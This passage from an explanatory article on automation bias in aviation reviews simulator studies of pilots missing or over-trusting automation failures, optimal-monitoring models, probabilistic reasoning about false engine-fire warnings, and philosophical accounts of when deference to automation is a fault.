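However, the Ames automation made a mistake that the pilot should have caught, such as loading the wrong altitude, whereas the Delft autopilot worked properly and the problem was elsewhere. The Delft pilots were also bound to notice eventually, because the aircraft would become hard to control, while an aircraft at the wrong altitude flies normally. The Delft experiment therefore measured how long pilots took to notice, and it doesn't show whether the Ames pilots would have missed fewer wrong altitudes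 if they had set the altitude by hand.

### Two-pilot crews with a hidden fuel leak

All the experiments described so far tested pilots one at a time. At the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) tested ten crews of two working Airbus A330 pilots for *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*. The A330 normally manages its fuel automatically. Each crew faced a fuel leak of 1.5 kilograms per second, or about 5.4 tonnes an hour, in the middle of a simulated Atlantic crossing. The researchers also made the automatic fuel management fail, so the leak was hard to tell apart from a computer fault.

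The researchers ended each session once the crew announced where they would divert, then projected how much fuel they would have left on landing. The best crew would have landed with nearly 4.5 tonnes. Two would have had about half a tonne or less, and another would have run out before reaching the airport.

Mohrmann and colleagues saw some crews wait for further warnings from a system that had already failed. They also described a "checklist bias", in which crews assumed that following the procedures would explain and solve the problem. In many cases, following them made the failure harder to understand because each step changed how the fuel system was set up. The Ames researchers had feared something similar in 1992.

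The study observed ten crews and did not measure how often the bias occurs. The researchers ranked the crews by performance, compared behaviour across the ranks and inferred that differences in behaviour had caused the differences in performance. That is a reasonable way to find ideas worth testing, but a better understanding of the fuel system would probably both change how a crew behaved and improve its performance. No crew flew with the automation working or without a checklist for comparison.

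The findings on experience are hard to reconcile. The researchers reported that pilots with less A330 experience relied more on automation and checklists, which would count against Mosier's argument that experience can make pilots more vulnerable. Yet they also concluded that differences in how well crews understood and controlled the automation were not directly attributable to experience. The study had ten crews, and in many of them the captain and first officer differed in experience, so it could not have settled how experience affects pilots' use of automation.

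Crews sometimes stop following the computer's instructions. Mosier and colleagues described a Qantas Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart after takeoff from Singapore in November 2010, damaging many other systems. The alerting system produced a very long list of actions and often directed the crew to repeat ones they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set the list aside, focused on finding out what still worked, and landed safely. They had more than 90 minutes to reach that decision, far longer than any pilot would take to respond to an engine fire.

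### Results that still need a second test

These experiments did not test some of the best-known Ames results. None repeated the false engine fire message, and none asked pilots afterwards to list the signs they had seen so that researchers could compare the list with what the simulator had shown. Mohrmann and colleagues came closest to the phantom memories when they remarked that some crew members under stress held on to an incorrect memory of a display, but they did not count how many. The Berlin students who misreported a reading are still the best evidence from outside Ames that people may remember what the automation led them to expect, but they were not pilots.

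These experiments also left out accountability and training about automation bias, so their results for wrong advice and hidden failures don't show whether the improvements seen in students would carry over to professionals.

The most important gap is that none of these studies compared solo pilots with crews. Layton, Zhang, Sarter and the Delft researchers tested pilots individually, and the Dutch fuel study tested only crews. Mohrmann and colleagues observed that crews performed better when the two pilots checked each other's actions. This suggests that a second pilot can help, but it compares good crews with poor ones, not crews with solo pilots. The Ames finding that errors persist in crews therefore still depends on separate experiments by the original team.

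The answer now matters for design as well as training, because designers are developing assistants that could take over part of a missing pilot's work. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*, asked four professional pilots to try one that carries out an engine shutdown checklist by itself, pausing before each step so that the pilot can intervene. The researchers studied what information pilots would need from it and left how far pilots would rely on it to later research. If the pilot does nothing, this assistant goes on to the next step, whereas pilots in the Ames simulators had to act to shut down the wrong engine.

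## Whether the errors show a bias or reasonable reliance

Calling an error a bias implies that the person should have done something else. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not by itself prove poor monitoring. An operator with several duties cannot watch every instrument all the time and should rarely check a system that rarely fails, so even someone who monitors well will sometimes miss a failure.

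They were writing about complacency, which researchers had mostly inferred from missed failures. The same objection applies to omission errors, which are also missed failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the word's use in accident investigations, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a poorly designed system.

### Comparing actual checking with the best possible

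Moray and Inagaki proposed a different test, which compares how often an operator looks at each display with how often they should. An operator is complacent if they look too rarely and sceptical if they look too often. By this standard, an operator who monitors as well as possible can still miss a failure, and a complacent one can catch every failure by luck.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated such an optimum for a simple flight simulation. Participants kept an aircraft on target with a joystick, managed fuel levels by switching pumps, and watched four engine gauges. Automation corrected most gauge faults. When it didn't, participants had ten seconds to step in.

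The researchers needed to know how much performance suffered when people looked at a display less often. They had people look at one display at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, and measured how badly they did. This gave a cost curve for each task, running from 0 for perfect performance to 1 for complete failure. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the number of looks per second at the gauges, the target and the fuel display, the best strategy minimizes

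*C*₁(*x*) + *C*₂(*y*) + *C*₃(*z*), with *x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1.

The limit of 1 assumes that each look takes a second. The answer was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the target every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

These intervals were almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of the faults or only 56.25%. The scoring of the gauge task explains this apparent contradiction of Moray and Inagaki. The researchers scored the percentage of failures missed, so missing both failures in a ten-minute block with the reliable automation counted as much as missing all seven with the unreliable automation. If every missed failure had counted equally, it would have made sense to check the gauges less often with the reliable automation. A look at the gauges at least ten seconds after the previous one would find a failure about once in 30 times with the reliable automation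 and about once in nine times with the unreliable automation.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the standard to 24 people whose eye movements they had recorded. Those with consistently reliable automation looked at the gauges significantly less than the others, and their strategy was further from the optimum. But they began to improve after the first three of twelve blocks, and by the eighth they were monitoring about as well as everyone else. The researchers concluded that this was not complacency, which should get worse as people spend more time with reliable automation.

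That conclusion is debatable. People who look too little are complacent by Moray and Inagaki's definition, even if they later improve. But the experiment supports measuring attention separately from results. This group kept missing more failures than the others even after its attention had recovered, so a researcher who counted only misses would not have noticed the improvement.

### The optimum in a cockpit

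The calculation is much harder for an airliner. It would require knowing the failure rate of every automated function, how long each failure can last before it does harm, how serious the harm would be, and what the pilot would neglect while checking. These also change during a flight. Bagheri and Jamieson treated their three tasks as equally important and assumed that people check at regular intervals, though they acknowledged that someone should check a fuel tank more often as it nears its limit. Similarly, a pilot has more reason to check the altitude just before levelling off than in the middle of a long cruise.

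In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that researchers should measure monitoring separately from its outcome. They proposed using models of attention that include both the effort of looking and the value of what a person might see. Such a model could assign different importance to a wrong altitude and a wrong radio frequency.

Mosier and colleagues were less willing to accept the objection. They replied that aircraft automation is so reliable that matching checks to its reliability would result in "almost no monitoring at all". This is a good argument against basing the amount of monitoring on reliability alone, but a standard that also considers the harm done by a failure could still require more.

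Suppose, hypothetically, that the automation loads one clearance in 10,000 incorrectly and that checking each one takes two seconds. Pilots would spend 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, looking at correct settings for each error they found. That is little time to spend keeping two aircraft from flying at the same altitude, but it may be too much for catching a wrong radio frequency, the failure that the solo pilots missed most often.

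### Whether the missed events were reasonable

It is hard to tell whether the solo pilots' errors show bias or reasonable reliance, mainly because nobody reported how often they looked at the relevant displays. The pilots also met three automation failures on a short simulated flight, far more than they would expect in an airliner. Habits that were reasonable in a real aircraft could therefore have produced many misses in the simulator.

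Still, the pilots could have caught these failures without watching continuously. Each failure followed an instruction, so the pilots knew when to check and what the display should show. A glance at the target altitude takes a second or two, and the pilots rated the altitude and heading failures as the most critical. An optimal strategy seems unlikely to miss nearly half of them, unless flying alone left the pilots too busy to look or they looked and misread the display.

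The student experiment on W/PANES gives better evidence of poor monitoring, because students without the aid caught nearly all the events that it failed to announce. Students with the aid did not track the target significantly better, as they should have if they had sensibly shifted their attention from the gauges to something more useful. They may have spent some of that attention reading the aid's messages, but the shift brought no clear benefit elsewhere.

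Using the aid was sensible because it improved the students' total score. But that doesn't justify leaving it unchecked, since students who also watched the gauges could have scored higher still.

### How much a fire warning should count

Moray and Inagaki's argument is less helpful for commission errors. It concerns how often to look for a problem that may not exist, but a pilot who sees a fire message already has a reason to look. The pilot has to decide whether to check other indicators before acting, and how much weight to give them.

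Probability theory offers a standard for this decision. The figures in this example are invented, because the experiments did not supply real ones. Suppose that real and false fire messages are equally frequent, so that a message alone means a 50% chance of fire. Five other signs normally accompany a fire. Each is missing in only 20% of real fires, independently of the others, and none appears without a fire. If all five are missing, the chance of fire is

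(0.5 × 0.2⁵) / (0.5 × 0.2⁵ + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.03%.

The first missing sign lowers the chance that the message was true from 50% to 17%, and the second lowers it to 4%. On these figures, a pilot who glanced at just two indicators would have strong evidence that the message was false.

The result depends heavily on assuming that half of all fire messages are false and that the signs are independent. Pilots probably regard the messages as far more reliable, and one broken connection could disable both a bell and a warning light if they receive their signal from the same detector. The table shows the chance of fire when all five signs are missing, under different assumptions. In every case, each sign is missing in 20% of real fires.

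| Share of fire messages that are real | Signs independent | One fault hides all five signs in 10% of fires | Signs always missing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% | 9% | 17% |
| 99% | 3% | 91% | 95% |

If fire messages are reliable and the other indicators tend to fail together, the engine is probably on fire even when only the message indicates it. The other indicators therefore show that the message is wrong only if they are reasonably independent of each other. A normal engine temperature is useful partly because a temperature sensor is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a fire bell.

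### The cost of waiting

A low chance of fire can still justify a shutdown if leaving a burning engine running is much worse than shutting down a good one. At a 9% chance, shutting down is better if an unattended fire would do more than 10 times as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown. At 0.03%, the fire would have to do more than about 3,100 times as much harm. Shutting down a good engine is also less serious on a 747, which has four engines, than on a plane with two.

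The pilots could also have checked first and then decided. Let *D* be the extra harm that a few seconds' delay would do in a real fire, and *S* the harm of an unnecessary shutdown. If the check would settle the question, it is worth making when

(chance of fire) × *D* < (chance of a false message) × *S*.

If half of all fire messages are false, checking one before shutting down the engine is worthwhile when the delay would do less harm in a real fire than an unnecessary shutdown would. If 99% are real, checking is worthwhile only when the delay would do less than one ninety-ninth as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown. A pilot who is very confident in fire messages could therefore be rational to act at once.

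Delay can be dangerous. Mosier and colleagues described an American Airlines MD-82 that had an engine fire shortly after taking off from St Louis in September 2007. The crew interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were turning back. US investigators concluded that delaying critical steps, including shutting off the engine's fuel, contributed to failures in other systems. But glancing at an engine's temperature takes far less time than talking to the cabin crew, so the accident is a poor argument against a quick check.

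Whether a pilot's reliance was reasonable also depends on training. An airline can weigh the risks in advance and tell pilots to act on a warning at once, and a pilot who obeys relies on the airline's judgment as well as on the computer. This could excuse the Ames pilots only if their training allowed them to shut down an engine on the EICAS message alone, and their questionnaire answers suggest it did not.

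The pilots' false memories also count against the idea that they took a calculated risk. Shutting down the engine was defensible under some assumptions about the odds, but most of the solo pilots remembered a second sign of fire that never appeared instead of giving that reasoning.

Mosier's idea of coherence provides a simpler standard that does not require knowing the odds. A fire message conflicts with five normal indicators, so a pilot should notice the conflict and try to explain it before treating the message as a diagnosis. A pilot who did this and then shut down the engine as a precaution would still have met the standard. However, the standard does not specify how long to keep investigating, and a pilot still needs some idea of the risks to decide that.

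### Negligence and deference

Philosophers disagree about whether a bias has to be a fault, which accounts for part of the dispute. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe two views. In the neutral sense, a bias is an assumption that helps people reach conclusions when the evidence leaves several possibilities open, and it may be harmless or even necessary. In the critical sense, it is a systematic departure from a standard of good reasoning. Assuming that EICAS is right is a bias in the neutral sense even if the assumption is sensible. Moray and Inagaki's objection applies only to the critical sense, because they ask researchers to show that people have departed from a standard.

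Jovchevski and colleagues use "automation bias" in the critical sense and divide it into two types. In weak automation bias, which they compare to negligence, people follow the automation without consulting accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, people attend to the contrary evidence but follow the automation anyway because they give it more authority than their own judgment.

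An error doesn't count as automation bias if the workload or the design of the system made it unreasonably hard to check the other evidence, even if that evidence was available in principle. The students using W/PANES could clearly have checked, since the gauges were on the same screen and students without an aid managed to read them. So could the pilots who received the fire message, because the researchers had reminded them of the other indicators. It is less certain that pilots could reasonably have checked for the quiet failures, because each was doing a job that normally takes two people.

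It is harder to tell whether the fire warning revealed weak or strong bias, because it is unclear whether the pilots looked at the other indicators. Any pilots who looked but misread them, as some of the Berlin students did, would not clearly fit either type, since they did check and did not knowingly defer to the computer.

Jovchevski and colleagues expected critics to call some cases of strong bias rational, because people who doubt their own judgment may have good reason to trust a system with a good record. They replied that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's actual abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. They identified such cases by checking whether relying on the system led to correct or incorrect decisions.

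One of their examples shows the difficulty with this test. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with an AI system's help, the experts gave up their own assessment for the system's. This made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias, but the experts may have reasoned the same way in the other 29. Judging the experts by the result repeats the mistake that Moray and Inagaki criticized.

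The Ames experiment provides even less evidence because the pilots received only one fire message, and it was false. To learn whether they trusted such messages too much, researchers would also have to include scenarios where the message was correct but there were few other signs of fire, then count how often acting on the message was right. A pilot who learned to ignore unsupported fire messages would avoid the error in the simulator, but might also ignore a real fire.

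Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong bias is also a moral problem. They say it can compromise people's autonomy, since people act against their own judgment, and their duty to exercise judgment when lives are at stake. The argument about duty comes partly from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people believe that a human should take responsibility for a decision to kill. In their view, the fact that a system is usually right is not enough to justify ignoring evidence in a particular case.

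In a cockpit, however, the question is whether an engine is on fire, and a warning system's track record helps answer it. In the example above, changing the share of real messages from 50% to 99% raised the chance of fire a hundredfold when the signs were independent. A pilot who gave the record its proper weight would be exercising judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that such deference can be rational, particularly when a system clearly outperforms people on tasks they cannot check in a reasonable time. Their criticism applies best to a pilot who believed the engine was fine but shut it down only because the computer had higher authority. The experiments do not show how many pilots, if any, did that.

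The remedies proposed by Jovchevski and colleagues include "defeaters", signals that draw attention to weaknesses in a system's advice or to evidence against it. For example, EICAS could display a normal engine temperature beside the fire message. The pilot could then check the message with almost no delay, which would make checking worthwhile even for a warning that is nearly always right. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that people may start to ignore such signals if there are too many, so the display would have to be selective.
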